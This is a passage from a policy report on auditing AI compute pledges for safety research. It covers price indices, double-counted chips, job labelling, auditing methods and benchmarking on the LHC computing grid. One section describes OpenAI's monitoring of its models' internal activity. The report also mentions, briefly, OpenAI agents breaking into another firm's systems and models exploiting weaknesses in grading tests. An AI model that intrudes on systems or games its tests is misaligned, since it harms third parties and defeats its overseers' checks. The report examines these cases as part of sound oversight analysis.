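If the company owns its chips, it might value them at current rents to show that it has provided $100 million worth. It could then take back about 1,900 of the researchers' 6,700 H100s in March 2026 without breaking its promise. The researchers would lose those chips just when other teams most wanted them. Valuing donated cloud credits raises the same difficulty.

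A pledge in chip-hours protects researchers from rising rents but leaves the company with the risk. A company that rents its chips may object, since the same number of hours cost 38% more in March than in October. The parties could share the risk by fixing the amount in dollars and setting a minimum number of H100-hours. With a pledge of $100 million and a minimum of 50 million hours, the company would have had to spend $117.5 million at March rents. The minimum would have made no difference in October, when $100 million bought 59 million hours.

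They could also adjust the dollar amount each year for changes in the price of compute. An index based on one chip becomes less useful as companies replace that chip, so they would need an index that can include new chips.

### Price indices for changing products

Government statisticians faced the same problem with computers. They needed to know how much of a rise in spending came from higher prices and how much from better machines. The invented example below shows their main methods. The A100 and H100 are on sale in the first year, the GB200 joins them in the second, and the A100 leaves the market in the third.

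| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 rent | $1.20 | $1.00 | – |
| H100 rent | $2.40 | $2.00 | $2.50 |
| GB200 rent | – | $3.00 | $3.60 |
| Average rent | $1.80 | $2.00 | $3.05 |
| Index of the average | 100 | 111 | 169 |
| Chained matched-model index | 100 | 83 | 102 |
| Chained hedonic index | 100 | 79 | 97 |

The average rent rises by 11% in the second year, even though both original chips have become cheaper. It rises only because the market now includes a faster and more expensive chip.

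A matched-model index avoids this error by comparing each chip only with itself. From the first year to the second, the rents of the A100 and the H100 both fall to 0.83 times their previous level, so the index falls from 100 to 83. From the second year to the third, the H100's rent rises by a factor of 1.25 and the GB200's by 1.20, so the index rises by their geometric mean, a factor of 1.22.

Chaining multiplies the comparisons together: 100 × 0.83 × 1.22 ≈ 102. Each comparison uses only the chips available in both of its years, so the A100 can leave the index and the GB200 can enter. An index restricted to chips available in all three years would depend on the H100 alone. The example weights every chip equally, but statistical agencies give more weight to products that people spend more on.

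In the second year, the matched-model index still misses the savings of customers who switch to the GB200, because it has no earlier GB200 rent to compare with the new one. The GB200 rents for $3.00 an hour and has 2.53 times an H100's rated speed, so it costs about $1.19 an hour per H100e, compared with $2.00 for the H100.

A hedonic index estimates the missing rent from the product's characteristics. In its simplest form, statisticians fit an equation such as

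log(rent) = *c* + *b* × log(rated speed)

to the products available in a given year. The coefficient *b* shows how strongly rent increases with speed. In the first year, the H100 has 3.17 times the A100's rated speed and costs twice as much, which makes *b* equal to 0.6. By this equation, a GB200 would have rented for $2.40 × 2.53^0.6 = $4.19 in the first year. Its actual rent of $3.00 in the second year is 28% lower. Averaging this fall with those of the A100 and H100 brings the hedonic index down to 79 instead of 83. Since all the chips in the third year also existed in the second, both indices then rise by the same factor.

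If the company had linked its $100 million pledge to compute prices, it would owe $102 million in the third year under the matched-model index and $97 million under the hedonic index. If the pledge were linked to average rent instead, the company would owe $169 million, mostly because the market had moved to faster chips.

A real hedonic index would include memory and the links between chips as well as speed. Estimating their separate effects requires many different products, and the market for AI chips offers few. The H200's memory bandwidth is 1.43 times the H100's, and its rent in August 2025 was 1.23 times as high. Attributing the whole difference in rent to bandwidth would imply that doubling a chip's bandwidth raises its rent by about 49%. But the H200 also has a larger memory, and the effects of bandwidth and capacity can't be separated by comparing only these two chips. A shortage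 can also distort the estimates, because customers who cannot find a fast chip will pay more for a slow one.

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates the country's gross domestic product, adopted a hedonic index for computers in the mid-1980s after working on the method with IBM. In 1996 it made chained indices its main measure of economic growth. Its previous method valued every year's computers at the prices of a single base year, which gave computers far too much weight in later years because their prices were falling rapidly.

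The bureau also warns against using chained dollar amounts to calculate shares, because the amounts for different parts of the economy do not add up to the total. The same applies to compute. A chained index is suitable for adjusting a pledge of $100 million from year to year, but an auditor calculating the safety researchers' share of a laboratory's compute in 2026 should use 2026 rents for all of the laboratory's chips.

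### The example fleet at market rents

The example laboratory owns its A100s and H100s, so it pays no rent for two-thirds of its fleet. An auditor can assign these chips their market rent, as government statisticians do for owner-occupied homes. With 10,000 of each chip, the safety share is the A100's rent divided by the sum of the rents of all three chip types.

Comparable rents for all three chips are hard to find. SemiAnalysis publishes only its one-year H100 index, sells its GB200 figures, and does not list the A100 among the chips it tracks. The table below therefore uses the published H100 rent of $2.35 and a range of assumed rents for the GB200 and A100.

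| A100 rent | GB200 at $3.00 | GB200 at $4.00 | GB200 at $5.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.80 | 13.0% | 11.2% | 9.8% |
| $1.20 | 18.3% | 15.9% | 14.0% |
| $1.60 | 23.0% | 20.1% | 17.9% |

If an A100 rents for about half as much as an H100 and a GB200 rents for $4.00, the safety share is 15.9% and the laboratory has broken its promise. With the GB200 at that price, the share would reach 20% only if an A100 rented for at least $1.59, or 68% of the H100's rent. That seems high for a chip with less than a third of the H100's rated speed.

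Most of these shares are well above the 8.2% implied by rated speed. If rents followed rated speed exactly, an A100 would cost $0.74 an hour and a GB200 $5.95. Older chips can rent for more than that because they are still good enough for some work. Li makes this point about the A100 and H100, which customers still use for smaller models.

If all rents rise by the same percentage, the safety share stays the same, so a promised share is less exposed to a shortage than a pledge in dollars. But a shortage may also raise the rents of old chips faster than those of new ones, as customers rent whatever chips are available. If the A100's rent rose from $1.20 to $1.60 while the others stayed at $2.35 and $4.00, the laboratory would go from breaking its promise to just keeping it, although its researchers had the same chips as before. If the price index is based on few trades, a few A100 rentals between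 related companies at an inflated price could have the same effect.

The laboratory could also gain by choosing which price to use for its rented chips. Suppose it signed its GB200 contract at $3.00 before the shortage and the market rent has since risen to $5.00. With the A100 at $1.20, the safety share is 18.3% at the contract price but 14.0% at the market rent. The market rent is the consistent choice, because the auditor already uses it for the chips the laboratory owns. Valuing the GB200s at the $14 that customers offered Amazon for a B200 would err in the other direction, reducing the safety share to 6.8%.

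Accounting costs would give a still lower figure. Cloud companies often spread the purchase price of their chips over six years. If the laboratory had bought its A100s in 2020 and done the same, it would have written off their full price by 2027. Its accounts would then show no spending on its safety researchers' compute except electricity and upkeep, even though those researchers had a third of its chips.

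## Deciding whose compute it is and what it was used for

The calculations for the example fleet count all 30,000 chips as the laboratory's, although a cloud company owns the 10,000 GB200s. They also treat everything the safety researchers run as safety work, and nothing that anyone else in the laboratory runs as safety work. A laboratory can change its safety share by disputing either assumption, without reallocating any chips.

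### Owners, renters and users

A company can own a chip, rent it, reserve it, control it or use it. A customer who rents a chip pays for access to it. If a customer reserves a chip, the provider must keep it available for them, and they pay even when it is idle. The party in control decides which job the chip runs next, and the user is the party whose job is running. In the example, the cloud company owns the GB200s, while the laboratory rents, reserves and controls them. If the laboratory let a university run experiments on them at weekends, the university would be the user during those hours.

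Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists chips under the companies that own them. A companion database lists them under the AI developers that have access to them, because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*). A chip that Amazon owns and Anthropic rents therefore appears under Amazon in the first database and under Anthropic in the second. Each count is correct, but adding the two companies' totals would count that chip twice. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts Nvidia chips by owner or operator and avoids the problem by leaving out tenants.

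Double counting matters most when both companies have promised compute for safety research. Suppose the laboratory gives its safety researchers 1,800 of the GB200s, or about 4,550 H100e, which is roughly what it needs to reach 20%. The cloud company could list the same chips as its own contribution. The two companies would then claim about 9,100 H100e between them, twice what the researchers received.

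### Models that cloud companies host

Customers can buy access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models directly from the developers or through cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. In the second case, the cloud company runs the model on its own chips and shares the revenue with the developer. Epoch AI estimates that how it treats this hosted compute could change its figures for the two developers by about 10 to 25%. The developers account for hosted compute differently, and Epoch AI follows each developer's practice.

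| | OpenAI, before 2026 | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays for the hosted compute | the cloud company | Anthropic |
| Revenue the developer records | 20% of sales | all sales, with the cloud company's share as an expense |
| Epoch AI's estimate of the developer's compute | probably leaves it out | includes it |

Epoch AI's high estimate is that Microsoft's hosting used 25% as much compute as OpenAI's own fleet. A few months earlier, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gave 25% as the likely figure and 50% as the upper bound.

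Epoch AI used revenue to estimate how much of Anthropic's compute went to models hosted by its cloud partners. Anthropic reportedly paid those partners $360 million as their share of 2025 sales. That was probably 20 to 40% of what customers spent on the hosted models, which suggests sales of roughly $1 billion, or 20 to 25% of the revenue from running Anthropic's models. Since most of Anthropic's compute spending went to research and training, hosting accounted for only about 10% of its compute.

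Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic each reported a safety share of 20% by its own method. If OpenAI added hosted compute equal to 25% of its fleet, its share would fall to 16%. If Anthropic left out the 10% of its compute that cloud companies host, its share would rise to 22%.

Revenue is a poor basis for attributing compute. OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their agreement in April 2026, and OpenAI no longer receives any share of Microsoft's sales of the OpenAI models it hosts. Under a rule based on revenue, the compute used to host those models would have dropped out of OpenAI's total when the new terms took effect, even if the same chips kept running the same models.

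### Crediting each chip-hour once

A better rule is to credit each chip-hour to the party that could have assigned the chip to a different job. Owners and renters both subtract the hours they rent out or pass on to others. This rule suits a promise to devote compute to a purpose, because a company can only devote chips that it can redirect. Epoch AI notes that a developer may be unable to move hosted compute to research, even if the developer pays for that compute.

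On its own, the rule creates a loophole. If the example laboratory used its GB200s only to serve customers, it could end the rental and let a cloud partner host its models instead. Its total would fall from 38,450 to 13,150 H100e, and its safety share would rise from 8.2% to 24%. An agreement can close the loophole by adding hosted compute to the denominator as a separate item. Two companies may then count the same chips in their denominators, which makes each promise harder to keep but does not let anyone claim credit twice. A total for the whole industry should instead add up the chips each owner has.

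Epoch AI counts a rented chip as used whenever the developer has access to it. For a promised share, a reserved chip should likewise stay in the laboratory's total while it is idle. If the GB200s were idle 40% of the time and the laboratory left out those hours but counted every hour of the A100s, its safety share would rise to 11%.

A laboratory might also want credit for chips it leaves idle on safety grounds. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI intended to release. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Fortune, 2026) reports that other research and customer services continued. If the example laboratory stopped its whole fleet for two weeks and counted the idle time as safety compute, its safety share for the year would rise from 8.2% to 11.7%. A pause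 may well reduce risk, but idle chips give safety researchers no compute, so they should not count towards a promise to provide it.

Some companies rent out chips they had bought for themselves. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had about 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026 and rented a data centre with about 280,000 of them to Anthropic. If a company in this position had promised 20% of its compute, it would owe 280,000 H100e if the rented chips counted as its own, but only about 220,000 if they didn't. Google, which rents compute to its own cloud customers, also agreed to rent 110,000 of SpaceX's chips from October 2026. If Google rented some of those chips to a customer, SpaceX, Google and the customer could all list the same chips.

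Cloud companies also sell interruptible time, which costs less because they can take the chips back at short notice. Laboratories often let low-priority jobs run until another team needs the chips. If the safety researchers could use all the H100s for six hours every night, they would gain an average of 2,500 H100e and their share would reach 14.7%. But they could not use this time for an experiment that needs 1,000 chips for a month without a break. A laboratory should therefore report guaranteed and interruptible hours separately.

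A laboratory inside a larger company may have no rental contract, only an allotment that its parent company can change. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had 1.58 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 46% of Google's working chips, with a 90% interval of 1.01 to 2.55 million. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute served its cloud business. Epoch AI does not know whether Google meant half of the power, the money or the computing speed, and it had to guess DeepMind's portion of each half. A promise of 20% of compute would come to about 320,000 H100e if DeepMind made it, and about 1 million if Google made it and counted every chip it owned. The agreement has to name the company making the promise and record the allotment at the start.

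### What counts as safety compute

The narrowest reasonable definition of safety compute covers only research that produces knowledge about making AI systems safe, while the broadest covers any computing that reduces risk. A definition in between would cover work that a company would not have done for commercial reasons alone.

Whether alignment training counts depends on the definition. OpenAI says it now applies alignment techniques at more stages of training, partly to make models more honest and to stop them from exploiting weaknesses in the tests that grade them. This reduces risk, so it counts under the broadest definition. But customers also want a coding model that solves the problem instead of tricking the test, so OpenAI would have a commercial reason to do much of this training anyway. Under the narrow definition, experiments to develop a new alignment technique count, but routine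 use of that technique on a product does not.

Evaluations are also hard to classify. A test of whether a model can break into computer systems measures how dangerous the model is, but also progress in a skill the company may want to sell. It seems reasonable to count a test that staff run to decide on safeguards, and to exclude one they run every day to choose between versions of a product.

General experiments are even harder to classify, because a study of how models change as they grow can help both safety researchers and the people building the next product. The AI agents researchers use in their work raise the same problem, since one agent may help with a safety experiment in the morning and a product in the afternoon. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of agent time a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the heaviest tenth of users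 were each using more than $7,000. Dividing this compute among teams by headcount would be inaccurate, because some researchers use more than ten times as much as others.

A broader definition of safety lets a company relabel more of its ordinary work as safety work. The narrow definition therefore seems best for a promise like OpenAI's 20% pledge, which was about solving a research problem. The company could report its other safety work separately, with its own target.

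### OpenAI's monitoring system

OpenAI's new monitoring system is a useful test of these definitions because it is clearly meant for safety and uses a lot of compute. Simple detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it generates. When they find something suspicious, they pass it to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's actions and reasoning. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

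OpenAI's monitoring system covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and all use of the more capable Astra with tools. OpenAI says monitoring takes compute equal to roughly 20% of "the inference compute being monitored", and that this varies substantially between workloads. This is much less than 20% of OpenAI's total compute. If the monitored work made up 10% of a laboratory's compute before monitoring was added, monitoring would take about 2% of the new total. If it made up half, the figure would be about 9%. OpenAI has not said what share of its compute it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so outsiders cannot calculate monitoring's share of the total.

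Suppose the example laboratory uses its GB200s, which amount to 25,300 H100e, entirely for monitored work and the monitoring itself. About 21,080 H100e would run the models and 4,220 would monitor them. Under the broadest definition, the safety share would be

(3,150 + 4,220) ÷ 38,450 = 19.2%.

The laboratory would almost have kept its promise, even though its safety researchers still had only the A100s. Under the narrow definition, the share would stay at 8.2% unless the laboratory also ran experiments to design better monitors. The intermediate definition gives no clear answer, because a company whose agents have broken into another firm's systems, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, has both commercial and moral reasons to monitor them.

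Counting monitoring towards a promised share creates bad incentives, even though monitoring does take chips away from the company's other uses. The laboratory would earn more safety credit by expanding the risky work that needs monitoring. It would also lose credit by making the monitors more efficient. If engineers halved the compute the monitors use, the share in this example would fall from 19.2% to 14.2%.

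Some borderline cases are too small to matter. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on compute to investigate the July attack. At $2.35 an hour, $15 million would buy 6.4 million H100-hours. A fleet as large as OpenAI's at the end of 2025 supplies that much in less than four hours, so including the investigation would hardly affect the company's share for the year.

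### Labelling jobs

Large laboratories use a job scheduler, a program that queues work and assigns chips to it. The simplest way to record what compute is used for is to require a purpose label when someone submits a job. The scheduler can refuse jobs without a label and log the label with the team's name, the project, the chip type and the hours. If someone changes the label later, the log should keep the old one too. When a researcher starts an AI agent, the agent's compute can take the label of the project the agent is working on.

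Some jobs serve two purposes. Suppose a training run takes 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and alignment training accounts for 5% of that. The laboratory could claim all 7.2 million hours by labelling the entire run "safety", 3.6 million by splitting the run equally between its two purposes, or 360,000 by counting only the extra hours that the alignment training required. Counting the extra hours is the fairest method, because the laboratory would have used the rest anyway. If the two kinds of training are mixed, engineers can estimate the extra hours by running a smaller version of the run with and without the alignment training.

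A company can easily change a label, and a promised share gives it a reason to do so. The example laboratory could raise its reported share from 8.2% to 20% by relabelling about 13% of the other teams' compute. A cap on capabilities research also gives a company a reason to relabel, since counting that research as safety work would free room under the cap.

Auditors can catch large-scale relabelling with a small sample. In this example, 59% of the compute labelled "safety" would have a false label. If an auditor drew five safety jobs at random, with each job's chance of selection proportional to its size, the probability that all five were genuine would be about 1%. Smaller exaggerations are harder to catch. If a company inflated its safety share from 18% to 20%, only a tenth of its "safety" compute would have a false label, and the auditor would need 29 draws for a 95% chance of finding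 a mislabelled job. These figures assume that the auditor can recognise a false label by reading the code and asking the researchers. That will often be difficult with general experiments, so the agreement should include worked examples of what counts as safety work. Comparing labels from before and after the company made its promise also helps, because a sudden rise in safety work without new safety staff or projects would be suspicious.

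### What the records can prove

An auditor can check a claim against several kinds of record, each of which leaves something out.

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud invoices | the types of chip rented and for how long | what ran on them, and any chips the laboratory owns |
| Scheduler logs | each job's team, label, chips and hours | whether the label is accurate, and jobs that bypassed the scheduler |
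| Chip telemetry (automatic readings from the hardware) | how busy each chip was | why it was busy |
| Power and network readings | when chips were working and which ones worked together | the purpose of the work |

Compute accounting means checking that a party's declared uses add up to the total compute it had or used. For the example's GB200s, the invoices should show 87.6 million chip-hours a year. Suppose the scheduler logs contain 79 million hours of jobs and telemetry shows 5 million idle hours. The remaining 3.6 million hours might be repairs, or jobs run outside the scheduler.

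If a laboratory has promised a share of its compute to safety, the auditor should take the total from the invoices and the safety hours from the logs. The laboratory then gains nothing by leaving other teams' jobs out of the logs, because the invoices include those hours. If restricted work is capped, the auditor should count unexplained hours as restricted work unless the laboratory can show otherwise. In this example, unexplained hours are 2.7% of the fleet's annual compute in H100e, so a laboratory that reported 18% under a 20% cap might be at 20.7%.

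The laboratory has no rental invoices for the A100s and H100s, because it owns them. An auditor would have to rely on purchase records, inspections and electricity bills. Rented chips are easier to check, but only if the auditor knows every provider. In 2026 OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, while Anthropic, which already used Amazon and Google, added SpaceX and CoreWeave. A laboratory could reduce its apparent total by leaving out a provider. Comparing the invoices with the total cloud spending in its audited accounts would reveal a large omission.

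### Cloud companies as intermediaries

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving cloud companies a formal part in AI regulation, much as banks have to identify their customers and report suspicious payments. Cloud companies would protect AI models from theft, keep records of who used how much compute, check customers' statements about their work, and cut off customers who broke the rules. The proposal is aimed at large AI developers, so most cloud customers would notice little difference.

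Providers already collect much of the necessary information. They record chip types and hours for billing, and customers can hardly alter those records. They also monitor power and network traffic to keep their equipment running, and some record how busy each chip is. The billing data set an upper limit on how many operations a customer ran, and the monitoring data narrow the estimate. However, providers normally cannot inspect a customer's code or data.

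Heim and colleagues also describe how a provider could check what kind of work a customer was doing. The provider would first use examples of known workloads on its large clusters to train a classifier, a program that sorts jobs by their patterns of chip activity and communication. Customers would declare what they planned to run, and the provider would investigate if the classifier's result was uncertain or didn't match the declaration.

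In one cited study, classifiers distinguished ten model designs with 95% accuracy. Classifying jobs would be harder in practice, because the researchers mostly ran the test jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware, and customers with something to hide could disguise their work. Even a 5% error rate might be too high if each error led to a report to a regulator. *Governing Through the Cloud* expects that providers can tell large-scale training from inference, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that this may become harder as the two kinds of work grow more alike.

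The main limitation of these readings for checking a promise about safety research is that they don't clearly show what the compute was used for. Training a model to be more honest can produce the same pattern of chip activity as training it to write better code. A cloud company can therefore confirm the total compute used to calculate a safety share, and perhaps how much went to training, but not that the work was about safety. To confirm that, an auditor needs the laboratory's own labels and access to a sample of its jobs.

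A cloud company may also have reasons to help a customer mislead the auditor. Heim and colleagues point to Microsoft's financial ties to OpenAI, Amazon's to Anthropic, and companies like Google that build AI models in their own data centres. They recommend extra outside scrutiny in these cases and suggest a scheme to encourage whistleblowers. They also say that a company should not escape the rules by calling its use of its own chips internal. The US executive order they used as a case study is no longer in force, but the technical parts of the proposal do not depend on it. If the operator and the provider both falsified their records, an auditor would need measurements that neither of them controlled.

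### A standard for compute accounting

Even honest records are hard to combine when each company keeps them differently. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues for a common standard for compute accounting. Many large companies already track compute by project, and the main cloud providers give customers tools to track their use, but the industry has no agreed way to document it. CSET compares such a standard to the generally accepted principles of financial accounting, which let a company combine records from several banks into one set of books and let investors compare companies.

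CSET expects a standard to help companies manage their compute budgets, measure the environmental effects of AI, study who has access to compute, and identify large models that may need extra safeguards. It wants the standards bodies NIST, ISO and IEEE to start from the methods large companies already use. Developers would also need better software, because many existing tools only estimate compute use and others work with only one vendor's products. The Frontier Model Forum has also called for clear standards, but only for the compute used to train individual models.

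The comparison with financial accounting is imperfect because banks in one country report balances in the same currency, while cloud companies report hours on chips that differ greatly in speed. CSET does not propose a common unit or a list of purposes, and agreement on either could take years. A standard could be useful before then if it required every provider to report the chip type, the hours reserved, the hours in use, and the name of any company the customer had passed the chips on to. An auditor could convert those hours into whatever unit was later agreed on, and could see when two companies were claiming the same chips.

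## Pooled and donated compute

Particle physicists have already agreed on a common unit of computing, which CSET leaves out of its proposed standard. They use it to pool computing from more than 160 centres with very different machines. US research programmes also share and give away computing time, including time on AI chips, but they convert between machines much more loosely.

### How the LHC grid works

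The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, has four large experiments: ALICE, ATLAS, CMS and LHCb. They process their data on the Worldwide LHC Computing Grid (WLCG). According to slides from CIEMAT, a Spanish research institute, the grid has 167 centres in 42 countries. Spain signed the grid's memorandum of understanding in 2007 and contributes 5% of the computing that ATLAS, CMS and LHCb need outside CERN.

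The members could have compared their contributions by cost. They decided against it because each country buys and runs its computers in its own way, as Giordano, Barbet and colleagues explain in *HEPScore*. Instead, they count the computing power that each centre delivers:

delivered power = processor time used × benchmark score.

The current benchmark is HEPscore23 (HS23), which rates general-purpose processors (CPUs) by how fast they run physicists' own software. A modern CPU has many cores that can each work on a separate task. *Life Cycle Analysis for Emissions of Scientific Computing Centres*, a 2025 paper, gives typical scores of 20 to 40 per core.

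The grid repeats the following steps every year:

1. **Requests.** Each experiment estimates how much computing it will need. The experiments submitted their requests for 2025 by 13 February 2024.
2. **Scrutiny.** A group of 11 experts compares each request with past use, questions the experiment and recommends an amount to a review board. Allton, Christakoglou and colleagues (2024), the members of this group, explain that the same referees examine ATLAS and CMS so that both get consistent treatment.
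3. **Pledges.** Countries enter the amounts they will provide in a central database. The deadline for 2027 was 14 September 2026, according to minutes of the WLCG management board.
4. **Benchmarking.** Each centre works out a score for every type of server it has and reports the average, weighted by the number of servers of each type.
5. **Job records.** The software that schedules jobs at each centre also records how much processor time they use. The centre sends these records to a central repository. In June 2026, 135 of 141 centres were already sending summaries instead of leaving that processing to the repository, as Corbett (2026) reports in *Accounting plans for the ENSURE project*.
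6. **Central accounting.** The accounting team multiplies each centre's processor time by its score. It publishes the results monthly and sends them to the agencies that fund the centres.
7. **Comparison.** The scrutiny group sets the computing used against the amounts it recommended and the amounts countries pledged, then considers the next round of requests.

Suppose a centre has 6,000 cores that score 20 and 4,000 that score 30, all in servers of the same size. Its average score is 24. If the experiments use 70 million core-hours in a year, the centre gets credit for 70 million × 24 = 1.68 billion HS23-hours. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives about 192,000 HS23-years. If the centre had pledged 200,000, it would have delivered 96% of its pledge.

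The average counts an hour on a slow core the same as an hour on a fast one. This makes little difference over a whole year if the experiments keep both kinds of core equally busy.

### Pledges and deliveries in 2023

The experiments used 13.5 million HS23-years of computing in 2023. The table shows the scrutiny group's figures for ALICE and ATLAS, in thousands of HS23-years.

| Experiment and provider | Recommended | Pledged | Used |
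|---|---|---|---|
| ALICE, CERN | 541 | 541 | 660 |
| ALICE, large national centres | 572 | 506 | 446 |
| ALICE, smaller centres | 592 | 567 | 555 |
| ATLAS, CERN | 740 | 693 | 675 |
| ATLAS, large national centres | 1,430 | 1,462 | 1,613 |
| ATLAS, smaller centres | 1,747 | 1,841 | 3,457 |

The large centres that serve ALICE supplied 12% less compute than they had pledged, apparently because ALICE had recorded little data from collisions of lead nuclei in 2022 and so had less work for them. Low use therefore does not prove that a member broke its pledge. An AI pool should record both the hours each member offered and the hours researchers used.

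The smaller centres that serve ATLAS supplied almost twice what they had pledged. ATLAS also obtained time on supercomputers outside the regular grid. Vega, which belongs to the European supercomputing programme EuroHPC, provided more than two-thirds of what ATLAS received from supercomputers that accept all its types of job. Allton and colleagues report such contributions in HS23-years after the experiments have used them. This extra capacity has been consistently available, but nobody commits it beyond the current year.

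The experiments use the extra capacity mostly for simulations, because they can delay simulations if the capacity disappears. This seems a good model for an AI pool, which could plan essential work around firm pledges and use surplus time for experiments that can wait.

A member that pledges benchmark units bears the risk of rising prices, as it would if it pledged chip-hours. ALICE-USA (2026), which provides computing for ALICE in the United States, had planned to buy new processors and storage for its 2026 pledges, but then reported that its budget and AI-related price rises had disrupted the plan.

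### Replacing the benchmark

The grid adopted its previous benchmark, HEPSPEC06 (HS06), in 2009. HS06 used programs from SPEC CPU 2006, a commercial test suite, that resembled the physicists' software at the time. Each program was 32-bit and ran on a single core.

As CPUs gained more cores and the experiments updated their software, the HS06 score became a worse guide to how fast that software ran. *Software and computing for Run 3 of the ATLAS experiment* (2024) describes it as no longer reliable for this purpose. SPEC, the organisation behind the test suite, also stopped supporting the suite in 2018. The physicists considered SPEC's 2017 suite, but its results correlated closely with HS06, and every centre would have needed a new licence.

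They built HS23 from their own programs instead. It contains seven workloads from five experiments, with two each from ATLAS and CMS and one each from ALICE, LHCb and Belle II. The workloads simulate collisions and detectors, or reconstruct particles from detector signals. The benchmark runs each workload three times and takes the geometric mean of the three results. A full test takes about three and a half hours on the reference server, and repeated tests agree to within 1%.

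All seven workloads have equal weight, which gives ATLAS and CMS twice the influence of the other experiments. Giordano and colleagues tried other weights and found that they made little difference. Removing any one workload also hardly changes the score, as Giordano (2023) reports in *HEPScore benchmark status*. The weights would matter more in an AI pool, because the relative performance of AI chips varies much more from one task to another.

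HS23 replaced HS06 on 1 April 2023. To make the change easier, the physicists scaled the new score to equal the old one on the reference server, which has Intel Xeon Gold 6326 processors. Centres had to use HS23 for new purchases but did not have to retest existing machines. In the accounts, every old HS06 score counted as an HS23 score (Dewhurst, *HEPScore*, 2023).

The two scores differ on other machines. Across the servers that Giordano and colleagues tested, the best-fitting line puts HS23 at 0.953 times HS06. The ratio is about 0.7 for processors from 2012 and rises on newer ones, though it stays below 1 on older processors. Dewhurst expected most of his centre's AMD machines to score slightly higher if the centre retested them.

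Suppose two centres each had a score of 100,000 HS06, one with processors from 2012 and the other with copies of the reference server. After the change to HS23, both received credit for 100,000 HS23, although the centre with the 2012 processors would have scored only about 70,000 in a new test. It therefore received about 43% more credit than it would have earned from that test.

*New benchmark and accounting workflow* (Andreeva and Coveney, 2022) reports that the grid could apply a single conversion factor to all centres when it adopted HS06. A single factor could not have corrected the scores this time, because the error depended on the processor. The exemption for old machines was a reasonable compromise, since retesting everything would have taken a lot of work and centres eventually replace their oldest machines. The same exemption would be riskier in an AI pool where one member contributed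 mostly old chips.

The accounting team also changed its software to accept both benchmarks. WLCG's *HEPscore accounting deployment update* (2024) describes work on a display that would show how much of the computing used was scored with HS06 and how much with HS23. An auditor could then see how much of a total still depended on the old HS06 scores.

### Checking the scores that centres declare

For years, the grid had no direct way to check whether the scores that centres declared were accurate. *Optimisation of ATLAS computing resource usage through a modern HEP Benchmark Suite* (Szczepanek, Giordano et al., 2025) describes a system that submits a benchmark job to each group of servers every four hours. The job runs alongside ordinary work, so it measures the performance physicists actually get. The tests covered 139 centres and used 0.06% of the total processing time.

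The researchers had enough data to compare declared and measured scores at 72 centres. They counted only differences of more than 25% as significant because the measurements were uncertain. They found such differences at 32% of these centres.

Most of the errors seem to have come from neglect rather than dishonesty. Administrators had created 80% of the database entries for groups of servers by copying older ones, and half of the entries had scores copied this way. The errors also went in both directions. At one centre, servers with newer ARM processors delivered nearly twice their declared performance. At another, servers from 2012 delivered less than declared because they still had their HS06 scores.

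Overall, the measured performance was 6% higher than the declared performance, so the pool received slightly more computing than its accounts showed. However, some members' shares were badly wrong, which a check of the total alone would have missed.

A server's score also depends on how busy it is. Cores share memory and other parts of the machine, so each core usually does less work when the others are busy. A pool that tested its machines while they were idle would overestimate what they could deliver under normal use.

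### Adding GPUs to the grid

The LHC grid's pledges do not yet cover GPUs. In April 2026 no experiment was ready to request or accept them, according to *WLCG Workshop on Heterogeneous Architectures* (Smirnova, Di Girolamo and Letts, 2026). The experiments want to use GPUs in the collider's next run, which begins in 2030. Because requests start about 18 months before deployment, the benchmark and accounting system must be ready by summer 2028.

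Physicists are developing a GPU version of HEPscore. By June 2026 they had identified eight workloads for it and were testing them on GPUs including the A100 and H100, according to IN2P3's *Retour HEPiX Spring 26* (2026), a French summary of a computing workshop.

Early results show why it will be difficult to agree on one score. In *GPU Benchmarking for HEP Workloads*, Darmora and Hofsaess compared an H100 with an A100 on three physics programs. The H100 was 2.6, 1.48 and 1.22 times as fast, although its rated speed is 3.17 times the A100's.

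The smallest difference came from a program in which a CPU prepares work for the GPU. The GPU spent much of its time waiting, so a faster one helped little. The largest difference arose partly because the A100s in the test could draw only 300 watts each. If an AI pool used these results as conversion factors, an A100 would count as 0.38 H100s based on the program with the largest difference and 0.82 based on the one with the smallest.

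A GPU's value to an experiment also changes as programmers adapt more software to it. ALICE can currently run 50 to 60% of its main processing on GPUs, which makes the whole job 2 to 2.5 times as fast. It hopes to reach 80% and a fivefold gain. These figures match a simple calculation in which the GPU's share takes almost no time, so that at 80% the remaining work takes a fifth of the original time. ALICE would then get twice as much benefit from the same GPUs, so a score measured today would soon be too low.

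For a machine that contains both CPUs and GPUs, Di Girolamo and Letts (2025), in *WLCG Open Technical Forum #6 Introduction*, suggest that adding the CPU and GPU scores might be good enough. However, the sum would overstate what most machines deliver, because it is hard to schedule jobs that keep both kinds of processor fully busy.

An AI pool could avoid some of these problems by running only one kind of work, such as training. But experience with the grid suggests that a good benchmark for very different GPUs takes years to develop, so a new pool would probably do better to start with rated speed and switch to a benchmark later.

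### Exchange rates in ACCESS

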